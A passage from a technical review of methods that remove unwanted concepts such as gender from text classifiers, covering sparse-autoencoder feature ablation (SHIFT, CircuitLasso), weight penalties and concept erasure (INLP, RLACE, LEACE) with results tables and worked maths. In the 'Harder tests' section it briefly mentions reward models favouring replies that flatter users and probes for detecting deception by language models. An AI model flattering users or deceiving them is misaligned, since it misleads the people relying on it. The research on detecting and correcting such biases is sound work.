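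Two of the comparison methods had an advantage over SHIFT because a program used gender labels from balanced data to choose what to remove. One removed neurons (single coordinates of the model's internal vectors) and did much worse than SHIFT, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also carried information about profession. The other removed sparse features and matched SHIFT's overall accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. A person reading the features without gender labels therefore chose at least as well as a program that had them.

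Retraining the head could have made it rely on gender again, because gender still predicts profession perfectly in the training data and any remaining trace of it would help. Yet the new head's predictions matched gender slightly less often than before, presumably because nursing and academic vocabulary now separated the two groups better than the remaining traces did. These figures show that the head hardly uses gender, but the edited embeddings may still reveal it.

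Marks and colleagues later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model, where the last step, retraining, was essential. Zeroing 43 of 46 features raised profession accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, while the concept bottleneck reached 90.2%. Gender was no longer causing the errors, since only 51.5% of predictions matched it. The published figures imply that the head was right about 99% of the time on one of the two unusual groups (female professors and male nurses) and 50% of the time on the other. This would be expected if zeroing the features had shifted the scores relative to the cut-off, as in the example above. Retraining raised accuracy to 95.0% and worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, almost the same as training on balanced data.

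### Specialised dictionaries

SHIFT can only remove what its dictionaries contain, and general-purpose SAEs often lack features for rare concepts. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) propose specialised SAEs, which are general ones trained further on text from a single domain. To build one for biographies, they gave five examples to a retriever, a program that finds texts with similar meaning. It returned 8 million tokens from the language model's training data, and they fine-tuned every SAE in Pythia-70M on those tokens. They also tested a badly incomplete dictionary by cutting the general one from 32,768 features to the first 4,096.

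| Dictionary | Profession / worst group, features dropped | Profession / worst group, head also retrained |
|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% / 76.0% | 93.1% / 89.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% / 88.5% | 93.4% / 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 features | 80.5% / 48.6% | 80.0% / 57.1% |
| Cut to 4,096 features, then specialised | 89.6% / 78.8% | 93.2% / 88.5% |

The specialised dictionary raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points before retraining but by only half a point after it. Some of the 12.5-point gain may come from how the features were chosen. Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels from balanced data to choose the features, tried between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. Their figures for the general dictionary are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who had a person choose 55 features without gender labels.

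The test with the cut-down dictionary shows that retraining helps only if the developer has first removed enough of the unwanted concept. When the dictionary had no specialised training, 68.2% of the head's predictions still matched gender after the features were dropped, and 68.8% did after retraining. The dictionary had lost some of its gender features, so SHIFT could not remove the information they represented, and the new head learned to use that information because it helped predict the skewed labels. Fine-tuning the small dictionary on biographical text fixed most of the problem.

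Gender is not a rare concept in biographies, so this experiment doesn't test what specialised SAEs are mainly for. Muhamed and colleagues tested that on physics papers, where SAEs trained on retrieved text had features for more of the rare words than SAEs trained on general web text. A change to the training loss helped further. Instead of the plain average over a batch of N examples, they minimised

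(1/t) × log[(1/N) Σ exp(t × lossᵢ)]

When t is close to zero, the formula gives nearly the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, while the formula gives 2.43 for t = 1 and 2.93 for t = 10. A large t therefore trains the SAE to reduce its worst reconstruction errors, including those on rare examples. The resulting features cover more rare concepts but tend to be broader, which makes it harder to remove one concept without affecting others. For the biographies, Muhamed and colleagues used the ordinary average.

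### CircuitLasso

Searching a whole network for influential features takes many passes through it. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, offer a cheaper method, CircuitLasso, which in this application looks at only one layer. They average each feature's activation over the tokens of a text and train a head on these averages, using the loss

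prediction loss + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_C|)

Here θⱼ is the head's weight on feature j. The penalty on absolute values, like the one in an SAE's loss, leaves most of these weights at or near zero. In a grammar task, 82% of the weights ended up below 0.01 in size, while the five largest were above 10. A person therefore has few features to inspect. Yin and colleagues rank the features by the size of their weights, look for those related to gender, and set their activations to zero. They then either keep the trained head or train a new one.

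The table compares the method with SHIFT, the concept bottleneck and a sparse linear probe. The probe is a linear classifier that uses only a few of the same sparse features, again with the irrelevant ones set to zero.

| Method (profession / worst group) | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% / 67.7% | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
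| Sparse linear probe | 84.0% / 70.0% | 90.5% / 87.5% | 95.0% / 91.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% / 75.8% | 77.5% / 50.5% | 81.5% / 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% / 91.4% | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

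CircuitLasso and SHIFT are about equally accurate. After retraining, CircuitLasso's profession accuracy is roughly one point higher on each model, but two reported results for SHIFT itself differ by almost as much. On Gemma-2-2B, Yin and colleagues report 94.2% for retrained SHIFT, while Marks and colleagues reported 95.0%. Before retraining, the two reports of SHIFT differ by 3 points in profession accuracy and 6 in worst-group accuracy.

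Yin and colleagues argue for CircuitLasso on the basis of speed, not accuracy. It took 37 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 258 for SHIFT, and 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times exclude the human work, and for a single classifier, reading about 60 features probably takes longer than running either method. The time saved matters more to someone with many classifiers to clean or a much larger model.

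In the table, the advantage of dropping features over the concept bottleneck shrinks as the language model grows. On Pythia-70M, retrained SHIFT beats the bottleneck by 21 points in the worst group. On Gemma-2-9B, the bottleneck matches the best dropping method in the worst group and trails it by about 2 points overall, although it uses a short list of keywords and no SAE.

### Deleting the words instead

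Critics who re-ran SHIFT on Pythia-70M argue that the nurses and professors are too easy a test. They first checked which of the 55 features were responsible for the result. Ten belong to the SAE at the model's input, usually called the embedding layer, where each vector represents a single token and contains no information yet from the surrounding words. A feature there can be little more than a list of words. Zeroing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% for all 55. Zeroing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found much the same.

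If the important features are lists of words, one can delete the words themselves. The critics removed pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary head on male professors and female nurses, without an SAE. Using embeddings from layer 1 of the model, the head reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. With a different model and the same words removed, they trained a head on only the average of the starting vectors, before any layer of the language model had processed the text. That head reached 92.7% accuracy.

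The layer 1 comparison somewhat favours word deletion. At layer 4, which SHIFT used, deletion gave 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. A developer with only the skewed training data would have had no obvious way to know that layer 1 was the better choice.

Deletion also worked better here than De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies would suggest, since those still revealed gender after a more thorough deletion. This is probably because being able to detect gender in a text is different from a head relying on it to classify. Nurses and professors do such different work that, once the most obvious signs of gender are gone, a head can do well by using profession. Weaker signs such as "husband" may remain in the text without influencing the head much.

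The critics object to the dataset and say explicitly that their results don't make SHIFT a bad method. SHIFT also has an advantage that their experiment could not show. To delete the right words, a developer must already know that gender is the problem and which words express it, whereas someone using SHIFT can learn both by reading the features. But after reading them, that person could delete the words without using the SAE any further. So far, the experiment supports sparse features more as a way to discover an unwanted concept than as a way to remove it.

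### Harder tests

The critics proposed testing SHIFT in settings where deleting a list of words would not be enough to remove the unwanted concept. They suggested a probe that detects deception by a language model, or a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies so that developers can train the chatbot to produce better ones. Reward models may favour replies that flatter the user, and flattery is harder to delete from a text than a word such as "she". In each case, the critics wanted SHIFT to beat simpler methods, such as word deletion and linear probes, by enough to justify the cost of training SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025) had already turned an automated version of SHIFT into a standard test of SAEs. The critics considered such follow-ups promising but still fairly artificial.

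*SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse features to counter a reward model's preference for certain formatting. It generates pairs of replies that differ in format or style, identifies the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them whenever the model scores a reply, without retraining the model. But formatting, like gendered pronouns, is on the surface of the text, so the critics could again ask whether stripping it from the replies before scoring them would work as well.

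*BiasReducer* (2026) targets flattery and a confident tone as well as length. It trains an SAE-like network to rebuild, from a few entries, the difference between a reward model's internal vectors for a preferred and a rejected reply. Ordinary training wouldn't determine which entry stands for which property, so the method assigns some entries in advance. The entry for length is trained to track actual differences in length, and rewrites that lengthen or shorten a reply establish which direction means "longer". The method therefore needs a developer who can name the unwanted properties and obtain examples of them, a requirement SHIFT was designed to avoid.

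Detectors of AI-written text raise a different difficulty, because a person may struggle to decide which features are irrelevant. One feature of Dugan and colleagues' detector for peer reviews responds to double colons after bold section headings. It was active in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. A detector that relies on it may fail as soon as a new model formats its reviews differently. But if AI systems consistently have this habit across contexts, it is legitimate evidence, and Dugan and colleagues see a good argument for keeping such features. They leave the decision to whoever runs the detector.

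They also tested whether dropping a feature has the same effect as removing what it describes from the text. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite documents to remove only what the feature's description mentioned, then compared the change in the detector's score with the feature's calculated contribution. For peer reviews, the rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81, depending on the version of the detector, and 89% to 99% of the features moved the score in the expected direction. For texts on varied subjects, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.62. A short description therefore often gives a fair idea of what dropping a feature will do, but it is less reliable on varied text.

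On Wu and colleagues' three tasks, where the unwanted features are much more varied than a few gendered words, dropping alone gained little.

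## What does penalising the classifier's weights add?

Wu and colleagues drop the unwanted features and also penalise the classifier head, adding to the training loss when its weights θ align with those features. On their three tasks, almost all of the improvement came from the penalty. They did not compare it with an equally strong penalty on randomly chosen features, so some of the improvement may have come from keeping the weights small.

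### The loss function

Wu and colleagues' SAE uses one matrix W both to encode and to decode. Each feature therefore has a single direction wⱼ, and its activation is the dot product x·wⱼ, or zero if that is negative. W₋ is the part of W that holds the directions of the unwanted features, one per column. Dropping them gives a new embedding x₊:

x₊ = x − σ(xW₋)W₋ᵀ

xW₋ contains the dot products of the embedding with the unwanted directions, and σ is the ReLU function. Multiplying by W₋ᵀ (W₋ with its rows and columns swapped) sums the unwanted directions, each weighted by its activation. The formula leaves out the SAE's other rule, which keeps only the 20 largest activations. That rule presumably applies to the subtraction too, since otherwise the subtraction would remove something for every unwanted feature with a positive dot product, and there could be thousands.

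The head then trains on x₊ with the loss

cross-entropy + β‖θW₋‖₁

θW₋ lists the head's alignments with the unwanted features, meaning the dot products θ·wⱼ of its weights with their directions. The L1 norm, written ‖…‖₁, adds up their absolute values:

‖θW₋‖₁ = |θ·w₁| + |θ·w₂| + … (over all the unwanted features)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three unwanted features, with alignments of 0.5, −0.3 and 0. The norm is the sum of their absolute values, 0.8, so with β = 3, the best value in Wu and colleagues' tests, the penalty adds 2.4 to the loss. A head whose weights are all zero has no penalty and gives every text a probability of 0.5, so its loss is −log(0.5) = 0.69. The head in the example would have a higher loss even if it classified every training text perfectly. At β = 3, the head with the lowest possible loss therefore has a penalty of at most 0.69,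 so the absolute values of its alignments add up to at most 0.69/3 = 0.23.

Using absolute values rather than squares matters most for small alignments. With absolute values, lowering an alignment by 0.01 always reduces the penalty by 0.01β. With squares, going from 0.5 to 0.49 would reduce it by about the same amount, but going from 0.02 to 0.01 would reduce it by only 0.0003β, so the penalty would do little to push small alignments to zero. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) describes the same contrast in ordinary logistic regression, where an L1 penalty produces weights of exactly zero and a squared penalty leaves small non-zero weights.

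In practice, the alignments probably end up small rather than zero. Dugan and colleagues used an L1 penalty to keep their text detector's weights sparse. They explain that putting the L1 term in the loss yields weights near zero but not exactly zero. With the Adam training algorithm, the weights also stopped getting sparser beyond a certain point, however strong the penalty. They switched to a simpler algorithm and, after each training step, moved every weight a fixed distance towards zero, setting it to zero if it was closer than that. Wu and colleagues train with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They could not simply copy this fix, because it needs a separate weight for each feature, whereas their alignments all depend on the same θ.

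### The sample-size argument

Wu and colleagues add the penalty because dropping a feature removes its direct influence but not its indirect influence through correlated features. Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint addresses both, but it requires knowing the average activation of each unwanted feature, and Wu and colleagues argue that no ordinary training set is large enough to estimate this.

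Suppose a feature is active in a share p of texts, and that its activations in those texts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. To estimate their average to within a margin d, the number of texts needed is

n = (1/p) × (1.96 × s/d)²

where 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation, s/d = 10, so the squared term is 19.6² = 384.16. That is the number of texts in which the feature must be active. If it is active in 1% of texts, the developer needs 100 times as many in total, or 38,416.

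Wu and colleagues call a feature that is active in 1% of texts an ideal case, and for their own dictionary that rate is very optimistic. Each text activates at most 20 of the 65,536 features, so the average feature is active in about 0.03% of texts and would need about 1.26 million texts. But the margin is strict, and doubling it cuts the requirement to a quarter, or 9,604 texts for a feature active in 1% of them.

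The main obstacle is that 5,000 training texts would include only about 50 that activate a feature that is active in 1% of texts, and only one or two that activate the average feature in this dictionary. A head could have zero covariance with the feature on those few texts and still rely on it in new ones. Error in estimating a feature's average activation is a less serious problem. If the estimate is wrong by e, the covariance formula is wrong by e times the head's average score, but subtracting the average score from every score first removes this error completely.

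The weight penalty avoids the problem because it depends only on θ and the dictionary, and not on how often a feature occurs. But it also measures something different. If the embedding is exactly the sum of its features, the covariance between the activation of feature j and the head's score is

Cov(aⱼ, θ·x) = Var(aⱼ)(θ·wⱼ) + the sum of Cov(aⱼ, aₖ)(θ·wₖ) over every other feature k

The sum at the end is the indirect influence, which comes from features that tend to occur together with j. The penalty contains only θ·wⱼ, so it depends on which features point in similar directions, not on which ones occur together.

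If an unwanted feature for "she" and a retained one for the name "Alice" have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 between them, a head with weights of length 1 along the "Alice" direction has an alignment of 0.6 with "she", and the penalty is 0.6β. If the directions are perpendicular, the penalty for the same head is zero, even if every text that mentions Alice also contains "she". Wu and colleagues expect the penalty to restrain unwanted features that the judge missed, provided these point in a similar direction to a feature on the list. This is plausible for "she" and "Alice", which are related in meaning, but less so for a hospital's name and an appointment date that happen to occur together in one dataset.

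### Results on three tasks

The experiments use embeddings from layer 16 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and repeat the training with six random seeds.

- **Toxic messages:** The head trains on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with a chatbot. Queries from people trying to provoke harmful replies serve as toxic examples, and ordinary requests for help as harmless ones. The test set is 2,853 real user queries from another dataset, ToxicChat.
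- **Preferred replies:** The head trains on the part of HH-RLHF in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. The test set is 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.
- **Disease diagnosis:** The head distinguishes pneumonia from upper respiratory tract infection, using a dataset of 529 conversations between patients and doctors for both training and testing.

In the first two tasks, a head that has learned quirks of HH-RLHF should do worse on the test set, which comes from elsewhere. The disease task is a weaker test of this because all its conversations come from one medical platform.

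The table gives F1 scores, with the standard deviation over the six seeds. All the methods except the first use early stopping, which keeps the version of the head that did best on held-out training data.

| Method | Toxic messages | Preferred replies | Disease diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 40.81 ± 2.79 | 67.26 ± 0.96 | 61.93 ± 5.77 |
| Early stopping only | 40.99 ± 2.38 | 69.01 ± 0.97 | 63.16 ± 3.66 |
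| Dropout (zeroing random inputs) | 41.43 ± 2.27 | 69.09 ± 0.56 | 64.65 ± 3.30 |
| L2 penalty on θ | 42.68 ± 2.30 | 69.20 ± 0.99 | 63.93 ± 2.33 |
| Focal loss (less weight on easy examples) | 41.25 ± 4.20 | 68.07 ± 1.58 | 64.70 ± 3.39 |
| Label smoothing (less extreme target labels) | 40.44 ± 1.26 | 69.02 ± 0.99 | 65.15 ± 3.61 |
| Spectral penalty on θ | 44.79 ± 1.83 | 71.47 ± 0.54 | 64.21 ± 3.81 |
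| Dropping and weight penalty | 50.38 ± 0.63 | 72.44 ± 0.14 | 68.18 ± 6.11 |

On toxic messages, the combined method beat the best alternative by 5.59 points, about seven times the gain's standard error across seeds. On preferred replies, the gain was 0.97 points, about four times its standard error, but this amounts to only 29 more correct pairs out of 2,985. On disease diagnosis, the gain was 3.03 points, about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

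On toxic messages, the published accuracy and F1 imply that the combined method wrongly flagged roughly 230 fewer harmless queries than early stopping alone and caught about 20 more toxic ones. One would expect this pattern if the head had been mistaking quirks of the HH-RLHF queries for signs of toxicity. The accuracy and F1 also imply that at least 12% of the test queries were toxic. Wu and colleagues give 7.33%, which may be the share in the full ToxicChat dataset.

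Wu and colleagues also varied β and the layer on the preferred-replies task. F1 stayed at 70 or above over a wide range of β and was close to its peak between 0.75 and 6. The combined method beat early stopping at all four layers they tried (8, 16, 24 and 32), and both methods did best in the middle of the network. The main result of 72.44 is also the highest score in the β test, so they may have chosen β on the test data. That would have made little difference, because F1 varied so little near its peak.

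### Dropping without the penalty

To see which part of the method mattered, Wu and colleagues removed one part at a time.

| Version | Toxic messages | Preferred replies | Disease diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping only | 40.99 ± 2.38 | 69.01 ± 0.97 | 63.16 ± 3.66 |
| Dropping only (β = 0) | 40.78 ± 2.50 | 67.54 ± 1.26 | 64.14 ± 4.15 |
| Dropping and penalty, SAE not fine-tuned | 49.45 ± 0.67 | 70.90 ± 0.19 | 63.33 ± 9.16 |
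| Dropping and penalty, SAE fine-tuned | 50.38 ± 0.63 | 72.44 ± 0.14 | 68.18 ± 6.11 |

Dropping features alone was no better than early stopping on toxic messages and about 1.5 points worse on preferred replies. Its small gain on disease diagnosis was well within the noise. Adding the penalty on the classifier's weights then raised F1 by 9.60, 4.90 and 4.04 points on the three tasks.

This result is very different from the one on nurses and professors, where a few features for gendered words carried most of the unwanted concept and dropping them worked well. Here, the unwanted features include any that have a recognisable meaning but that the judge did not consider clearly relevant, such as features for the phrase "over the" or a user's "I'm thinking about getting". Dropping so many features may remove useful information along with the quirks. The classifier head can also still use the part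 of the activations that the sparse features don't reconstruct.

Wu and colleagues take the ablation as support for their hypothesis that unwanted features still have an indirect influence after they are dropped. The results fit that hypothesis, but they would look the same if the head had simply benefited from smaller weights.

### Targeted penalty or general shrinkage

The weight penalty may help partly by keeping all of the head's weights small, which often improves a classifier's performance on new data. Mistral-7B's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates. After fine-tuning, about 53,000 of the SAE's features were active on the toxicity data, but the paper doesn't report how many of them counted as unwanted. If more than 4,096 did, their directions could easily span the whole space, and only θ = 0 would be perpendicular to all of them. The penalty then couldn't rule out the unwanted features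 without ruling out everything else. It would make θ smaller overall, especially in directions where many unwanted features cluster.

Some of the results suggest that the benefit comes from general shrinkage. Without fine-tuning, nearly half of the SAE's features never activated on the toxicity data and its reconstruction error was almost twice as high, yet F1 on that task fell by less than a point. If the benefit depended on penalising exactly the unwanted features, a much worse SAE should have lowered F1 more. The penalty also made results far more consistent across seeds on the first two tasks, as a strong general penalty would.

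The general penalties may have been too weak for a fair comparison. Wu and colleagues tried strengths between 0.0001 and 0.01 for both the L2 and the spectral penalty. For a head with a single weight vector, the spectral norm is the vector's length, which an L2 penalty also limits. The two penalties should therefore have nearly the same effect at suitable strengths, but the spectral one scored about 2 points higher on both toxic messages and preferred replies. The difference presumably comes from their strength or exact form, which suggests that better tuning could have raised the L2 score and perhaps both.

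The most direct way to check how much of the gain comes from shrinkage alone would be to penalise the same number of randomly chosen features, because many random directions together penalise θ about equally in every direction. Wu and colleagues did not run this check for their penalty. Marks and colleagues ran the equivalent check for dropping features, and zeroing random features did almost nothing.

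### Other missing comparisons

They also did not test the penalty without dropping. Since dropping alone gained nothing, the penalty might work as well alone as it does with dropping. That would make the classifier simpler to run, because the developer would need the SAE only during training, instead of having to pass every new text through it before the head can classify the text.

The closest evidence on this comes from image classification. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) trains heads on embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and penalises their weights without dropping anything. Its unwanted concepts are named ones, such as a background, rather than sparse features. The training data contain no counterexamples at all; for instance, every photograph of a waterbird on land is gone. For a concept with embedding m, the penalty is

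(τ²/N) × the sum over the N classes of (θₖ·m − average of θₖ·m over the classes)²

where θₖ is the weight vector for class k and τ is a constant from CLIP. If two classes have dot products of 0.8 and 0.2 with m, each differs from the average by 0.3, so the penalty is 0.09τ². With two classes, it is zero exactly when θ₁ − θ₂ is perpendicular to m, so that the concept raises or lowers both scores equally and cannot change the prediction. This is the same condition that Wu and colleagues' penalty aims for with each unwanted feature. The heads relied less on the penalised concepts and had higher worst-group accuracy. A penalty on weights can therefore work without dropping, at least for a few named concepts.

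Wu and colleagues also did not test concept erasure. Erasure needs labelled examples, which are hard to obtain for thousands of miscellaneous features, but it is feasible for known biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) erases such biases from reward models. It subtracts the average embedding of examples without a bias from the average of examples with it, then removes the resulting direction from every embedding before it reaches the reward head. Comparing the weight penalty with this method on preferred replies would show whether the penalty works better than erasing a few well-known biases.

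The largest gap is that no experiment directly measures whether the head still uses the unwanted features. A higher F1 on new data is only indirect evidence. Wu and colleagues could have reported the alignments before and after training, or added "According" to the test queries and counted how many predictions changed. They also present the method as useful for fairness and privacy, but none of the three tasks involves a sensitive attribute, and they don't compare results between groups. The penalty alone cannot improve privacy, because it leaves the embeddings unchanged.

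### Later work

No other group appears to have published a direct test of Wu and colleagues' penalty by December 2026. Later work on reward models mostly uses other methods. *SteerRM* leaves the reward head unchanged, while *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains a new one directly on SAE activations with the ordinary training objective. A weight penalty would be easy to add to this new head because each unwanted feature has its own weight. Dugan and colleagues' method could then set those weights to exactly zero.

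*One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025) uses a less closely related penalty. It trains many linear probes on a language model's internal activations and adds a loss based on the dot products between their weight vectors, so that different probes pick up different information. The strength of this loss changes during training according to how similar the probes are. The loss separates the probes from one another but does not keep any of them away from an unwanted concept.

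Two papers on ordinary regression suggest a way to improve the penalty. Wu and colleagues apply the same β to every unwanted feature, although their judge grades relevance on a four-point scale. A developer could instead penalise a "No" more heavily than a "Maybe". *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (2026) similarly uses a language model's judgements to set a separate L1 penalty for each named column in a dataset. It then uses held-out data to decide how far to trust the judgements, and includes versions that ignore them in case they are uninformative. This safeguard matters because, according to *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), these methods depend heavily on the quality of the language model's judgements, which is hard to measure in practice. For an unwanted concept, the held-out data would also have to differ from the training data, because if gender predicts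 profession equally well in both, validation would favour ignoring a correct judgement that gender is irrelevant.

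## How do methods that erase a concept from labelled examples work?

Concept erasure uses examples labelled for the unwanted concept to change the embeddings so that a given class of predictors can no longer recover it. A developer who knows that gender is the problem and has gender labels can therefore skip the search for sparse features. Older methods train a classifier to detect the concept and use it to guide the removal, which can leave some of the concept in place and hurt performance on the task. Newer methods use averages to calculate what to remove. On the data used to fit them, they provably leave no linear predictor of the concept with a lower loss than a constant guess. They can still hurt performance on the task if the concept is correlated with the task label.

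### Adversarial training

Adversarial training removes a concept while the network that produces the embeddings is still learning. Three parts train together: an encoder that turns text into an embedding, a head that predicts the task label from it, and an adversary that predicts the concept from it. The adversary minimises its own loss, while the encoder and head minimise

task loss − λ × (adversary's loss)

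This trains the encoder to produce embeddings that lower the head's loss and raise the adversary's. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary implements this. It passes the embedding through unchanged, but multiplies the gradient coming back from the adversary by −λ.

If the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, the concept appears to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked whether it was by freezing the encoder and training a fresh probe with the same architecture as the adversary. The tasks were predicting a tweet's sentiment and predicting whether it mentioned another user. The unwanted concepts were the tweet author's race (with dialect as a proxy), gender and age. They balanced the data so that guessing would score 50% and the task label would not help predict the unwanted concept.

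| Task and concept | Fresh probe, ordinary training | Fresh probe, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries ended at around 50% accuracy, but the fresh probes scored higher in every case. Adversarial training had removed very little of the information about gender and age. On sentiment and race, the probe reached 59.7% when Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested it on tweets the encoder had never seen.

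A likely reason is that the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current weights, whereas a fresh probe trains on fixed embeddings. Rare words may also contribute, because the encoder gets few chances to adjust their embeddings. The tweets that the probes consistently classified correctly did contain rarer words. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once, but no setting worked well in every case. On the sentiment task, using five adversaries lowered the leakage of race from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with λ = 5 the sentiment head learned nothing.

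This form of adversarial training also requires retraining the encoder, so a developer who receives embeddings from a frozen model cannot use it. Later methods edit the embeddings without changing the model.

### Iterative nullspace projection and RLACE

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept, and call its weight vector w.
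2. Subtract from every embedding its component along w, which gives x − (w·x / w·w)w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited embeddings, and stop if it does no better than chance.

After the second step, the old probe gives every embedding the same score, but a new probe may still predict the concept. A small example shows this, using four points from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) with labels added here. Each point is a biography with two coordinates. The first, x₁, is 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor. The second, x₂, is x₁ plus 1 for a woman or x₁ minus 1 for a man, so it mixes profession with gender.

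| Biography | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Male nurse | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Female professor | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Male professor | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | – | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

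The best probe for gender computes x₂ − x₁, which is 1 for women and −1 for men, so w = (−1, 1). After INLP removes this direction, all four points lie on a diagonal line. Women average 0.5 on each coordinate and men −0.5, so the embeddings still partly reveal gender. The rule "woman if x₁ is above −1" classifies three of the four points correctly. A second round removes the diagonal as well, which deletes everything, including profession.

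Real embeddings have more dimensions, but INLP can remove many of them. Belrose and colleagues used it to try to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the embeddings of BERT, an older language model from Google. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict a word's part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

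RLACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2022, fixes the number of directions to remove in advance and searches for all of them together. It treats the search as a game between a projection P, which removes k directions, and a linear probe:

choose P to maximise (the lowest loss that any linear probe can reach on Px)

RLACE trains the probe and the projection alternately by gradient descent. The projection can only delete k directions, so there are far fewer ways for it to hide the concept than for an encoder in adversarial training. On BERT's embeddings of De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, RLACE brought gender prediction close to chance with a small change to the embeddings, but INLP did not. However, RLACE was about 100 times slower than Belrose and colleagues' closed-form method.

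### Mean projection and spectral attribute removal

Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no probe. It takes the average embedding of the women, μ₁, and of the men, μ₀, and removes the direction between them:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

x → x − (δ·x / δ·δ)δ

In the example, the women average (0, 1) and the men (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2). Mean projection sets x₂ to zero and leaves x₁ unchanged. The two averages are now identical, and these four points no longer contain any information about gender. *One Bias After Another* removed biases from reward models in the same way.

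*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which handles concepts with more than two values, such as a document's language. SAL computes the covariance between every coordinate of the embedding and every value of the concept. A singular value decomposition of the table of covariances gives perpendicular directions in the embedding, ordered by how strongly they covary with the concept, and SAL removes the first k. A concept with two values has only one such direction, δ, so SAL is the same as mean projection in that case.

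### The LEACE theorem

The inventors of mean projection and SAL did not prove that their methods stop every linear predictor. Belrose and colleagues did, by showing that three statements about embeddings x and a concept z are equivalent:

- The embeddings linearly guard the concept, meaning that no linear predictor of z has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This has to hold for every convex loss, including cross-entropy.
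- Every value of the concept has the same average embedding.
- Every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z.

If the average embedding is the same for women and men, no linear predictor of gender can do better than one that gives everybody the same answer, as long as the loss is convex. With a convex loss, giving every woman the average of the women's predictions would not increase the average loss on the women. Because the predictor is linear, that average is also its prediction for the women's average embedding. The same holds for the men, and since their average embedding is identical, both groups would get the same prediction.

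Equal averages are also necessary. Start with a probe that makes the best constant guess, which is the share p of women in the data. With z equal to 1 for women and 0 for men, the slope of its cross-entropy loss with respect to its weights is

−Cov(z, x) = −p(1 − p)δ

If the averages differ, this slope isn't zero, so moving the weights slightly in the direction of δ lowers the loss.

The theorem also connects erasure to Zafar and colleagues' constraint, which limits the covariance between gender and the score of one head. If gender has zero covariance with the embedding, every linear head satisfies the constraint, even when that limit is zero.

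The guarantee is about loss, though, and a linear rule can still be more accurate than chance. Suppose four women have values −3, 1, 1 and 1 along some direction, and four men have 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so a probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But the rule "woman if positive" is right for six of the eight.

### LEACE and the smallest change

Belrose and colleagues considered every edit of the form Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a vector. Such an edit guards a two-valued concept exactly when P turns δ into zero. Many matrices do this, including the one that turns every embedding into zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit with the smallest mean squared change. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

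x → x − [u·(x − μ) / u·δ]δ, where u = S⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average of all the embeddings and S is their covariance matrix. Like mean projection, LEACE moves each embedding along δ. In mean projection, the distance moved depends on the embedding's position along δ, but in LEACE it depends on the position along u, the direction whose score best predicts the concept by least squares.

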